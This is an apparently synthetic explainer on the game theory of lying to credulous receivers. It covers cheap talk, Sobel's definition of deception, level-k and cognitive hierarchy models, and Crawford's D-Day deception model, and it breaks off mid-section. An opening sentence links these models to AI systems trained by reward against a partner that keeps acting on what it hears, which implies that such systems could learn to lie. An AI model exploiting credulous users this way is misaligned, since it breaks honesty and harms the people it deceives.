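# Lying to naive receivers in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

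## Why does standard theory say that nobody is fooled, and what do credulous receivers change?

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something that the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The standard analysis assumes that each player correctly anticipates how the other will behave, which implies that a receiver will ignore costless messages from a sender whose interests oppose his own. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop that assumption and describe players who reason only a few steps from a simple starting rule. Some receivers in these models take messages at face value, so a sender can gain by lying. The models also bear on AI systems trained by reward against a conversational partner whose behaviour never changes, since such a partner may keep acting on whatever it hears.

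### Cheap talk, best response and equilibrium

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Such talk can still have large effects. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that it does not change payoffs directly, but people respond to it, and their responses do change payoffs.

They illustrate this with a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. If Sally is happiest in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to mislead Rayco, so she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. But suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

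A strategy is a full plan of what to say in each situation, or what to do after each message. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, each of which is a best response to the others. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, stresses that equilibrium combines two assumptions: players choose sensibly given what they expect of each other, and their expectations are consistent with one another. He considers the second assumption far stronger, and it is the one that level-k models relax.

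Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores the sender's messages, she may as well send ones unrelated to the truth, and if she does that, he is right to ignore them. The existence of this equilibrium alone proves little. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in the case where Sally wants the job that fits her, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The stronger claim is that when interests are fully opposed, no equilibrium does better than babbling.

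### The zero-sum argument

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. The value *v* is the most that the receiver can expect to earn without a message, acting only on the prior odds.

In equilibrium the receiver earns at least *v*, because he can ignore every message. He also earns at most *v*. The sender could send the same message in every state. The receiver's response would then be the same in every state too, and such a response earns him at most *v*. Since she loses whatever he gains, this strategy limits her loss to at most *v*, and her equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for her. The receiver therefore earns exactly *v*, and communication benefits neither player.

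Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states that every equilibrium of a zero-sum cheap-talk game is payoff-equivalent to babbling. The sender may reveal some information, but none that benefits the receiver. Wolitzky adds that the result does not extend to games where the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders but one player's gain doesn't equal the other's loss. Crawford applies the same logic to messages about what the sender intends to do. An informative message would help the receiver and therefore hurt the sender, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative.

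Yet Crawford observes that deception is common and often works, even in zero-sum games. His best-known case is the Allies' decoy army before the D-Day landings of 1944. He finds a similar puzzle where interests conflict only in part. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, which he cites, the Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget rated the marketing firm LifeMinders a share to accumulate and buy while his bank was courting it for business. The price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and Blodget kept the rating in public while disparaging the share in private emails. An investor and an analyst both want the investor to sell on bad enough news, so equilibrium theory allows some information to pass between them. But it doesn't explain why investors would be systematically misled by someone whose motives they could work out. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people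 seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

### Lies and deception

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deceiving, though people often use the words interchangeably. In his definition, whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and what the sender believes to be true. Suppose that a message has the accepted meaning "the true state is one of those in the set Θ₀". It is a lie if the sender knows that the true state is outside Θ₀. A seller who calls an item good, knowing it is bad, has lied even if nobody was listening.

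Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. In the sense that matters for a self-interested sender, it means inducing a false belief in the receiver to one's own advantage, by a false message or by a true one. Sobel's formal definition leaves out the advantage and compares messages. Let μ(·|*m*) be the receiver's beliefs after message *m*, and let θ be the true state. Then *m* is deceptive if the sender had another message *n* available such that

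μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1, μ(θ|*n*) is above zero, and ρ is some belief that gives the truth no chance at all. The beliefs after *m* are those after *n*, diluted with error. With only two possible states, this just means that *m* leaves the receiver thinking the truth less likely than *n* would have done.

Lies need not deceive on this definition. Letters of recommendation overstate candidates' merits, but a reader who knows by how much can discount them and form accurate beliefs. True messages can also deceive, as in an example Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming waits in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao expects a trick, reads the fires as a sign that the road is clear, and walks into the ambush. A receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived, since no other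 message would have brought him closer to the truth, so in a babbling equilibrium the sender may lie most of the time without deceiving anyone.

The distinction between lying and deception matters to anyone who wants to punish dishonesty. Unlike cheap-talk models, the model in *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) includes one penalty for departing from the literal language and another for distorting beliefs. Heavier penalties for lying reduce exaggeration but make messages less informative, because a sender held to the literal language passes on its imperfections. Heavier penalties for deception have the opposite effects.

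Whether anyone is fooled in equilibrium also depends on the definition of deception. A good poker player bluffs some of the time, and her opponents may know exactly how often and still fold to a weak hand. By Sobel's definition she has deceived them, and equilibrium permits it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose rival definition Sobel discusses, count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the prior information and the strategies that players actually use. Equilibrium rules out such beliefs, so the standard claim that nobody is fooled is true in the narrower sense that receivers know how often they face a bluff, even though they can be wrong about a particular hand.

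Sobel defines a credulous receiver as one who, when told that the state is in Θ₀, rules out all other states and keeps the prior odds among those in Θ₀. Every lie therefore makes him certain of something false, and if the sender benefits from his mistake, the lie is deception in the full sense.

### The seller game

A numerical example shows how such receivers change the incentives. A seller has an item that is good with probability 0.4 and bad otherwise, and only she knows which. She says "good" or "bad", and the buyer then decides whether to buy. He gains 1 from a good item, loses 1 on a bad one, and gets 0 if he doesn't buy. She earns 1 from a sale, whatever the quality.

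Strategic buyers understand how the seller behaves and best-respond to it. Without information, they expect a purchase to be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so they don't buy. They buy only if they think the item is at least as likely to be good as bad. If they bought more often after hearing "good" than after hearing "bad", the seller would call every item good. The probability that an item called good really was good would then still be 0.4, and nobody would buy.

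A more general argument covers the remaining cases. Wolitzky notes that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the truth must expect the same payoff from every message she uses in equilibrium. So if one of the seller's messages sometimes led to a sale, all of them would. Buyers would then have to put the chance of a good item at 0.5 or more after every message. This is impossible, because their beliefs must average to the prior of 0.4 across messages, so nothing sells and the seller earns 0.

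The game is not zero-sum, because both sides would benefit from the sale of a good item. They lose that sale because the seller cannot convince the buyer that the item is good. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) derives the same failure in a model of conflict and reassurance, where every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. In that model, even a tiny difference between types in the payoff they lose by sending a message is enough to make messages somewhat informative again.

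Now let a share *q* of buyers be credulous and the rest strategic, with the seller unable to tell them apart. She says "good" every time. The credulous buy, the strategic learn nothing and stay away, and she earns *q* on average. (If *q* is at most one half, there are also stranger equilibria in which strategic buyers treat the word "bad" as a recommendation. They pay her exactly *q* as well.)

How lying compares with honesty depends on whether buyers know that the seller must tell the truth. If she chooses to be honest but strategic buyers, having no reason to trust her, still ignore her, she sells only good items and only to credulous buyers, and earns 0.4*q*. Lying earns *q*, which is more if any buyers are credulous. If something binds her to honesty and every buyer knows it, all buyers, including strategic ones, buy whenever she says "good", and she earns 0.4. Lying then earns more only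 when *q* exceeds 0.4. If all buyers are credulous, lying earns 1 and honesty earns 0.4.

So a seller facing few credulous buyers would like to commit to honesty, but she has no way to do so in a cheap-talk game. If she could commit to any rule in front of strategic buyers, she would prefer calling every good item and two thirds of the bad ones "good" to being strictly honest. Buyers who heard "good" would then face even odds that the item was good and be just willing to buy, so she would sell 80 per cent of the time. Economists call this kind of commitment Bayesian persuasion.

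A credulous buyer facing the lying seller loses 0.2 on average, whereas he would have gained 0.4 with an honest seller. If all buyers are credulous, the lie creates no value and transfers 0.6 per encounter from the buyer to the seller. If some buyers are strategic, the lie also destroys value, because those buyers turn down good items that an honest seller could have sold them.

### What the gain from lying depends on

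The seller profits from her lie when she and the credulous buyers share the literal meaning of "good", her interests conflict with theirs, and some buyers do not adjust to her strategy.

The ordinary meaning of words matters little among purely strategic players. Farrell and Rabin remark that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco understood the code. Credulous buyers respond to a word's dictionary meaning, so a seller can influence them by saying "good", but only if they know the language.

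A small change to the game can remove the conflict of interest. If the seller had to refund every bad item and bear some cost in doing so, she would not want to sell one. In a subtler case from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. She does not care which he buys, so she has no motive to lie about which is better, although she would still want to exaggerate the quality of both. In his example, a truthful comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

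The remaining condition is that the buyer's action changes with the message but not with the strategy that produced it. If a credulous buyer noticed that the seller calls everything good and stopped buying, *q* would fall, which would reduce her income. Rigidity alone does not make a buyer exploitable, because a buyer who never listens to sellers is also rigid, and no lie can affect him.

Crawford suggests that people first work out what a message literally says, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then consider the sender's incentives. He grants that the evidence for this is limited. A credulous receiver stops after the first step, and a sender who expects this has good reason to lie.

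## How do level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe a few steps of reasoning?

Some buyers in the seller game were credulous by assumption. In level-k models, such buyers are at the lowest level of reasoning. A seller who lies to them reasons one step further, and a buyer who sees through that seller reasons one step beyond her. Most people reason only a few steps.

### From a guessing game to level-k

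Stahl and Wilson, in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), and Rosemarie Nagel, in a 1995 experiment, first studied such models. Stahl and Wilson tested a theory in *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995) with five types of player of limited rationality, who differ partly in how they picture the other players.

Nagel's experiment is the simplest illustration. As Crawford (2014) describes it in *Behavioural Economics*, 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a fraction *p* of the group's average won a prize. If *p* is 2/3, a guess above 67 makes no sense, because the average cannot exceed 100. If nobody guesses above 67, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and the argument continues down to 0, the equilibrium. None of Nagel's subjects guessed 0 at first, and their guesses bunched around 50*p*, 50*p*² and 50*p*³,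 which for *p* = 2/3 are about 33, 22 and 15.

In the level-k account, a level-0 player picks a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses two thirds of 33, or about 22. In general, a level-k player best-responds to the belief that all others are at level *k* − 1.

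Every player from level 1 upwards chooses sensibly given her beliefs, but her beliefs about other players are too simple. She reasons in a limited number of steps and avoids the circular reasoning of equilibrium, where each player's best choice depends on the other's. A level-2 player works out what level 0 does, then what level 1 does, and then her own choice.

Level-k models do not require anyone to actually be at level 0. Crawford (2024) reports in *Strategic Thinking* that estimates of these models usually find people only at levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 0 may then be only a level-1 player's assumption about how others behave.

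### The cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!,

where τ is the mean number of steps. Each further step requires all the calculations of the earlier ones, so they expected fewer and fewer people to take it. The Poisson distribution fits this idea because the ratio of *f*(*k*) to *f*(*k* − 1) is τ/*k*, which shrinks as *k* rises. If τ is 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and 13 per cent at level 3.

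A level-k player in this model knows the relative shares of the levels below her, but believes that nobody reasons as far as she does. She therefore gives level *h* the weight

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)] for *h* < *k*,

and gives all other levels no weight. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player puts weight 0.223/(0.223 + 0.335) = 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1. In the guessing game she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7. A level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.2.

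The figure of 1.5 comes from Camerer and colleagues, who estimated τ separately in 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. In four of five data sets, letting the share of each level vary freely improved the fit by less than 1 per cent. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005) reported further support for the Poisson form. But the estimates vary with the game and the players, and in unpublished data on signalling games τ was below 1. Signalling games are the ones most like games in which people lie, because one player has to infer something from what another chooses to reveal. Camerer and colleagues suggest that this inference uses more working memory, leaving less for further steps of reasoning.

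Economists disagree about which model describes people better. Players at higher levels have more accurate beliefs in the cognitive hierarchy model but less accurate ones in the level-k model, where a level-5 player expects to meet only level-4 players, who are rare. Camerer and colleagues count this against level-k, though they grant that it fits the data about as well. Crawford replies that a cognitive hierarchy player must know τ, a fact about other people that she cannot work out from the rules of the game, and that "most subjects are not econometricians". He adds that a level-0 share of 22 per cent is far above less restricted estimates.

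Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested these beliefs directly by asking some participants to predict how others had played. A typical predictor expected a few people to follow a naive strategy, others to best-respond to it, others to best-respond to them, and so on. This supports the cognitive hierarchy model's assumption that people expect others to reason at a mixture of levels, although a person can expect a mixture without knowing the true proportions.

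The difference between the models affects whether a sender has reason to lie to credulous level-0 receivers. A level-2 sender in the level-k model is sure that no receiver is credulous. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5, every sender above level 0 believes that at least 22 per cent of receivers are level 0, so she always has some reason to lie to them.

### Level 0 when people can talk

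In games without messages, level 0 usually picks at random. Crawford illustrates why with an episode from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*. The hero, Ash, must flee north or south along a road, and his pursuers must choose a direction before they learn his. The south is warm, while the Himalayas lie to the north and winter is coming. If the pursuers chose at random, Ash would do better to go south because it is warmer. Pursuers who expect this reasoning go south too. Ash's mentor foresees this and tells him to ride north, and he escapes. The random level 0 represents a first reaction to one's own payoffs, before any thought about what the other side wants.

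Level-0 behavior has to be defined differently in games with messages. If level-0 senders chose messages at random and level-0 receivers ignored them, every higher level would babble too, and messages would never affect what anyone does. Crawford therefore starts from the literal meaning of messages, with a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes the message.

Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* introduces literal meaning differently, in a model where senders announce what they intend to do. A level-0 player knows which actions are available but not their payoffs, so she picks an action at random and is indifferent about which message to send. Players also have a very weak preference for honesty, which determines the message only when they are otherwise indifferent. A level-0 sender therefore announces her action truthfully.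 A level-1 receiver believes her because he assumes she is level 0.

This small assumption is enough to make senders at higher levels lie. In one of their games, the sender chooses W or X and the receiver chooses Y or Z. W pays the sender more than X whatever the receiver does. The receiver prefers Y if the sender plays W, and Z if she plays X. If she plays W and persuades him to choose Z instead of Y, she earns 4 instead of 3 and he earns 0 instead of 2. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose at random, so she gains nothing by lying and announces W and plays it. A level-2 sender expects him to believe her, so she announces X and plays W. From level 3 upwards, receivers ignore the message and choose Y.

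The same assumptions lead to honesty if both players gain from coordinating. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe, but a hunter who cooperates alone earns nothing. Ellingsen and Östling show that without communication, every player at level 1 or above plays safe. If one player can speak first, a level-2 sender says she will cooperate, the receiver believes her, and she keeps her word. Whether a step of reasoning leads a sender to lie therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the receiver's trust.

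### The chain in the reporting game

In the reporting game, the sender learns a number *S* and reports a number *M*. The receiver then chooses an action *A*. The receiver wants *A* to equal *S*, while the sender wants it to equal *S* + *b*, where the bias *b* is positive. The analyst Henry Blodget was in roughly the sender's position.

Crawford derives the levels as follows, leaving aside the ends of the scale:

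- A level-0 sender reports *M* = *S*, and a level-0 receiver chooses *A* = *M*.
- A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose whatever number she reports. She wants him to choose *S* + *b*, so she reports *S* + *b*.
- A level-1 receiver expects this inflation and chooses *M* − *b*.
- A level-2 sender expects him to subtract *b*. She wants *M* − *b* to equal *S* + *b*, so she reports *S* + 2*b*.
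- A level-2 receiver subtracts 2*b*.

Each further step adds another *b*. If a sender expects the receiver to subtract (*k* − 1)*b*, she chooses *M* so that *M* − (*k* − 1)*b* = *S* + *b*, which gives *M* = *S* + *kb*. A receiver who expects that report subtracts *kb*.

When a level-*j* sender meets a level-*m* receiver, the receiver chooses *S* + (*j* − *m*)*b*. The sender gets exactly what she wants only if she is one level above him. If they are at the same level, her lie does not mislead him. A level-1 receiver who meets a truthful sender wrongly suspects a lie and chooses *S* − *b*.

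A sender can also reason too many steps ahead. Suppose her loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's action and her ideal, (*A* − *S* − *b*)². If a level-2 sender meets a credulous receiver, he chooses *S* + 2*b*, which overshoots her ideal by *b*, so she loses *b*². She would have lost the same amount by telling the truth, because he would have chosen *S*. A level-3 sender loses 4*b*² against the same receiver, so she would have done better to tell the truth.

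Anyone who knows the sender's level can still work out *S* from the report, however inflated it is. In equilibrium, by contrast, a large enough bias leaves only babbling, where reports carry no information about *S*. Crawford attributes the difference to the truthful starting point, because every later step retains some of that honesty.

This reasoning does not fully work at the ends of the scale. Suppose that *S* is a whole number from 1 to 5 and *b* is 1. A level-1 sender reports 5 whether *S* is 4 or 5, because she cannot go higher, so a receiver who hears 5 cannot tell which it is. He also never expects to hear 1, so the model needs an extra assumption about how he would interpret it. Ellingsen and Östling assume in their own games that a player who gets an unexpected message attributes it to the highest level below their own that could have sent it. Here, that would be a truthful level-0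 sender.

### Two messages

With only two messages, a sender cannot exaggerate a little more at each step of reasoning. Suppose an attacker has chosen which of two places to attack and sends the defender a message naming one of them. The defender can guard only one place, and the attacker wins if he guards the wrong one.

A level-0 attacker names the place she will attack, and a level-0 defender guards the place she names. A level-1 attacker expects him to believe her, so she names the other place. A level-1 defender expects a lie and guards the place she did not name. A level-2 attacker expects him to invert her message, so she tells the truth. A level-2 defender expects the truth and believes her, and the pattern repeats at higher levels.

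| Level | Reporting game: sender says | Reporting game: receiver chooses | Two messages: sender | Two messages: receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *S* | *M* | tells the truth | believes |
| 1 | *S* + *b* | *M* − *b* | lies | inverts |
| 2 | *S* + 2*b* | *M* − 2*b* | tells the truth | believes |
| 3 | *S* + 3*b* | *M* − 3*b* | lies | inverts |

An honest message in this game is therefore hard to interpret, because it may come from a naive attacker or from one who hopes the defender will expect a lie. In the reporting game, by contrast, senders at each level inflate their reports by a different amount.

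The seller game produces a similar alternation, though its buyers never take a message to mean its opposite. A level-1 seller calls everything good, so a level-1 buyer learns nothing from the word and does not buy. If he heard "bad" and believed it, he would not buy either. A level-2 seller therefore expects no sale whatever she says. Ellingsen and Östling assume a weak preference for honesty, so she tells the truth. A level-2 buyer believes her, so a level-3 seller calls everything good again.

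### Papers number the levels differently

In the table, a level-*k* receiver best-responds to a level-*k* sender, and a level-(*k* + 1) sender best-responds to a level-*k* receiver. The level numbers below follow the table, so a level-1 receiver discounts by *b* and only level-0 receivers are credulous.

Some papers instead have both senders and receivers respond to the level one below their own. A level-1 receiver is then credulous, because he responds to the truthful level-0 sender. The level-2 receiver is the first to discount the message, and the level-3 sender is the first to report *S* + 2*b*. Crawford uses both conventions in one lecture. He calls Kongming, who lit campfires where he lay in ambush, a level-3 player, and Cao Cao, who took the fires for a trick, a level-2 player. In the table they are at levels 2 and 1.

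The numbering of levels affects how one reads the evidence. If an experiment finds nobody at level 0, there are no credulous receivers in it by the table's numbering. The other numbering puts credulous receivers at level 1, where estimates commonly place many people. Ellingsen and Östling's believing receivers are also at level 1.

### The cognitive hierarchy in the same games

A worked calculation shows how mixed beliefs change the size of the lie. Let τ be 1.5, let the sender's loss be the squared distance above, and let level-1 receivers subtract the full *b*. A level-2 sender gives weight 0.4 to credulous receivers, who choose *M*, and 0.6 to level-1 receivers, who choose *M* − *b*. With squared losses, she does best if the average action equals her ideal:

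0.4*M* + 0.6(*M* − *b*) = *S* + *b*, so *M* = *S* + 1.6*b*.

Her counterpart in the level-k model says *S* + 2*b*. The smaller lie is a compromise, because credulous receivers choose *S* + 1.6*b*, which is too high for her, and level-1 receivers choose *S* + 0.6*b*, which is too low. Her expected loss is 0.24*b*², compared with 0.4*b*² if she said *S* + 2*b* and 0.6*b*² if she said *S* + *b*.

The result depends on the shape of the losses and on what level-1 receivers believe. If her loss were the distance from her ideal, she would cater to the majority and say *S* + 2*b*. If level-1 receivers put a weight of 0.4 on truthful senders and 0.6 on senders who exaggerate by *b*, and had no other information about *S*, they would subtract only 0.6*b*. She would then say *S* + 1.36*b*. The value of τ matters less. At τ = 1, she would weight the two groups equally and say *S* + 1.5*b*, provided level-1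 receivers again subtracted the full *b*.

In the game with two places, whether a level-2 player lies can depend on τ. If τ is 1.5, she thinks 60 per cent of defenders invert her message, so she tells the truth, as in the level-k model. If τ is below 1, she expects most defenders to believe her, so she lies. The low estimates of τ from signalling games therefore suggest that the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models could make opposite predictions about her.

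### Can a freely chosen level 0 fit anything?

A researcher who can choose level 0 after seeing the data can explain almost any behaviour. Suppose that senders in the reporting game inflate by 5*b*. The researcher could place them at level 5, or could assume that level-0 receivers subtract 4*b* from everything they hear, which would put the same senders at level 1.

Researchers can be tempted to adjust level 0 to fit the data. In three of the games that Stahl and Wilson studied, many people chose the equilibrium strategy, which players starting from a random level 0 cannot reach in any number of steps. Camerer and colleagues left these games out when they estimated a common τ for that data set. They remarked that one could fix the problem by letting some level-0 players choose the equilibrium strategy. That would improve the fit, but it would build the observed choice into the model's starting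 point.

The obvious remedy is to fix level 0 before looking at the data. Crawford lists three starting points for different settings: random choice in most games without talk, attraction to whatever stands out when labels or payoffs are striking, and truthfulness when players can communicate. The second leaves researchers more freedom than the third, because they have to judge what stands out, whereas a message such as "the number is 4" has a literal meaning that everyone can agree on in advance.

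For games without talk, there is good evidence that some people do reason from a random starting point. Crawford describes an experiment that he and Miguel Costa-Gomes published in 2006, in which 88 people each played 16 different two-person guessing games without learning the results. Each game had between 200 and 800 possible guesses, yet 43 people each matched a single rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2 and 3 level 3, all starting from a random level 0, while 8 followed equilibrium. So many exact matches would be very unlikely by chance. But nobody sent messages, so the experiment cannot confirm the truthful starting point.

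Ellingsen and Östling tested how much their results depend on their version of level 0 by letting some level-1 players believe that receivers copy the announced action instead of choosing at random. Their main mechanisms still worked. When they removed the weak preference for honesty, however, talk had no effect, which conflicts with many experiments. Their conclusions therefore depend much more on literal meaning than on how a level-0 receiver acts. Since level 0 exists mainly as a belief other players hold, Ellingsen and Östling call for data on beliefs, which researchers could gather by asking people what they expect or by tracking what information they look up.

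Rival models also leave choices to the modeler. In quantal response equilibrium, players make random errors and correctly anticipate how often others will make them. Crawford cites a 2008 proof by Haile and colleagues that, without limits on the form of the errors, this model can perfectly fit any data set with one observation per player in each game. This is a fair criticism of quantal response equilibrium, but it doesn't restrict the choice of level 0.

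In the reporting game, the literal meaning of messages restricts what a level-k model can predict. If level 0 is truthful and credulous, a level-k sender must inflate her report by a whole multiple of *b*, apart from errors and the ends of the scale. She must never understate, and her inflation must double when *b* doubles.

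## When does lying pay in Crawford's model?

In the game with two places, a level-k attacker prepares for only one kind of defender, either one who believes her message or one who inverts it. A better-informed attacker would know that she might meet either kind, or a defender who understands the situation as well as she does. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; journal version 2003), Crawford works out what such an attacker should say and where she should attack.

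### Two unequal targets

Crawford's example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The sender, the Allied command, attacks Calais or Normandy. The receiver, the German command, defends one of them. They choose at the same time. Each cell below gives the sender's payoff first, then the receiver's.

| | L: defend Normandy | R: defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| U: attack Calais | *a*, −*a* | 0, 0 |
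| D: attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The sender wins only if she attacks an undefended place. Calais is closer to England, so an unopposed landing there is worth more, which is why *a* is above 1. Before anyone acts, she sends either *u* ("I will attack Calais") or *d* ("I will attack Normandy"). The message is nonbinding and doesn't directly affect payoffs.

In the standard equilibrium, the receiver ignores the message and both players randomise. If he defends Normandy with probability *q*, the sender earns *aq* on average by attacking Calais and 1 − *q* by attacking Normandy. These are equal when *q* = 1/(1 + *a*). Similarly, he is indifferent between defending Calais and Normandy when she attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*). She then earns *a*/(1 + *a*) on average, and he loses that amount.

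With *a* at 1.4, the sender attacks Calais about 42 per cent of the time and earns 0.58. She attacks it less than half the time, even though it is the more valuable target, because the receiver defends it more than half the time. Randomising this way secures her 0.58 against any receiver, so 0.58 is the benchmark for judging whether lying pays.

### Liars, Truthtellers, Believers and Inverters

Crawford then fills each role at random from a population of types. Most follow the level-k rules for two messages. Because only behaviour matters for payoffs, he groups the levels:

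- Liars are senders at odd levels. They say Normandy and attack Calais.
- Truthtellers are senders at even levels. They say Calais and attack Calais.
- Believers are receivers at even levels, including the credulous ones at level 0. They defend the place named.
- Inverters are receivers at odd levels. They defend the other place.

Liars and Truthtellers both attack Calais because each expects to fool the receiver. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe her, so she says Normandy and attacks Calais, which would earn her *a*. Saying Calais and attacking Normandy would earn her only 1. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to invert her message, so she says Calais and attacks it.

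The remaining players are sophisticated. They know the shares of all types and best-respond, allowing for the chance of meeting another sophisticated player. Let *rb*, *ri* and *rs* be the shares of Believers, Inverters and sophisticated players among receivers, and *sl*, *st* and *ss* the shares of Liars, Truthtellers and sophisticated players among senders.

The other types' behaviour is fixed, so Crawford can take it as given and study the remaining game between a sophisticated sender and a sophisticated receiver. Each encounter is still zero-sum, but the two players' expected payoffs no longer add up to zero, since each also expects to meet other types. Suppose the sender says Normandy and attacks Calais, while the receiver always defends Calais. She earns *a* from every Believer she meets, and he loses nothing.

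Her message is also no longer cheap talk in this smaller game, because changing it changes what Believers and Inverters defend, which directly changes her expected payoff. The babbling argument relied on receivers adjusting to her strategy, and these receivers don't adjust. A sophisticated receiver can also learn something about the sender from the message, because Liars always say Normandy and Truthtellers always say Calais.

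### Choosing a message and a target

Suppose that sophisticated senders are rare. Nearly every attacker then heads for Calais, so a sophisticated receiver defends Calais whatever he hears. The sophisticated sender cannot influence him by talking, and has four options:

| What she says | Where she attacks | Whom she beats | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | *a*·*rb* |
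| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated receivers | *rb* + *rs* |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | *a*·*ri* |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated receivers | *ri* + *rs* |

Whether the sender lies depends only on whether Believers outnumber Inverters. If they do, lying earns her more than telling the truth for any given target. If Inverters are the larger group, telling the truth earns her more, and she deceives by doing so.

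Her choice of target depends on the sophisticated receivers as well. Take the case where Believers are the larger group. Normandy is better for her when

*rb* + *rs* > *a*·*rb*, or equivalently *rs* > (*a* − 1)·*rb*.

If the sender attacks Normandy instead of Calais, she gives up *a* − 1 against each Believer but gains 1 against each sophisticated receiver, who is defending Calais. When *a* is 1.4, Normandy is the better target if there are more than 0.4 sophisticated receivers for every Believer.

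The sophisticated receiver's behaviour must also be a best response. Only a Liar says "Normandy", so when he hears it he defends Calais at no risk. When he hears "Calais", the sender is either a Truthteller who will attack Calais or a sophisticated sender who will attack Normandy. He loses 1 if he defends Calais against a sophisticated sender, and *a* if he defends Normandy against a Truthteller. He therefore defends Calais as long as *ss* is below *a*·*st*. If sophisticated senders are more common than that, he would switch to defending Normandy, and the players have to randomise.

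### Who wins and who loses

Suppose *a* is 1.4 and the population is as shown in the table below. Believers outnumber Inverters, so the sophisticated sender lies. She feints at Calais because saying Calais and attacking Normandy earns her 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, while saying Normandy and attacking Calais would earn her 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. The receiver's condition also holds, since 0.20 is below 1.4 × 0.20 = 0.28.

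| Type | Share of its role | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated sender | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Liar | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Truthteller | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sophisticated receiver | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Inverter | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| Believer | 0.45 | −1.04 |

The sophisticated sender earns well above the benchmark of 0.58, and much of that comes from Believers' losses. Averaged over all types, though, senders earn 0.59, almost the same as in the standard equilibrium, so the main change is in how gains and losses are distributed. Sophisticated receivers and Inverters lose much less than 0.58, because most senders predictably attack Calais after saying Normandy.

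Liars account for 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 of the Believers' loss of 1.04, and sophisticated senders account for the other 0.20. A Believer is better off meeting a sophisticated sender than a Liar, because the sophisticated sender takes Normandy from him, while the Liar takes the more valuable Calais.

The sophisticated receiver loses 0.20 without misunderstanding anything. After hearing "Calais", he thinks attacks on Normandy and Calais are equally likely, and he defends Calais because a mistake there would lose him more. The summary of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* describes rational players in such equilibria as exploiting others without being fooled themselves. Sobel's definition of deception supports that description. If the same sender had said "Normandy", the receiver would have taken her for a Liar and ruled out an attack on Normandy. She wins by lying even though her lie leaves him closer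 to the truth than her honest message would have.

### How sophisticated players can protect the credulous

The outcome is quite different if sophisticated players are common in both roles. Suppose senders are 80 per cent sophisticated, 15 per cent Liars and 5 per cent Truthtellers, and receivers are 80 per cent sophisticated, 15 per cent Believers and 5 per cent Inverters.

If sophisticated receivers always defended Calais, the many sophisticated senders would all attack Normandy, and defending Calais would be a mistake. So sophisticated players on both sides randomise. After hearing "Normandy", the 15 per cent of receivers who are Believers defend Normandy, and sophisticated receivers defend it one third of the time, so the total chance that it is defended is 0.15 + 0.8/3, or about 42 per cent. After hearing "Calais", the 5 per cent who are Inverters defend Normandy, and sophisticated receivers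 defend it about 46 per cent of the time, which again gives about 42 per cent. The sender therefore earns an average of 0.58 with either message and either target.

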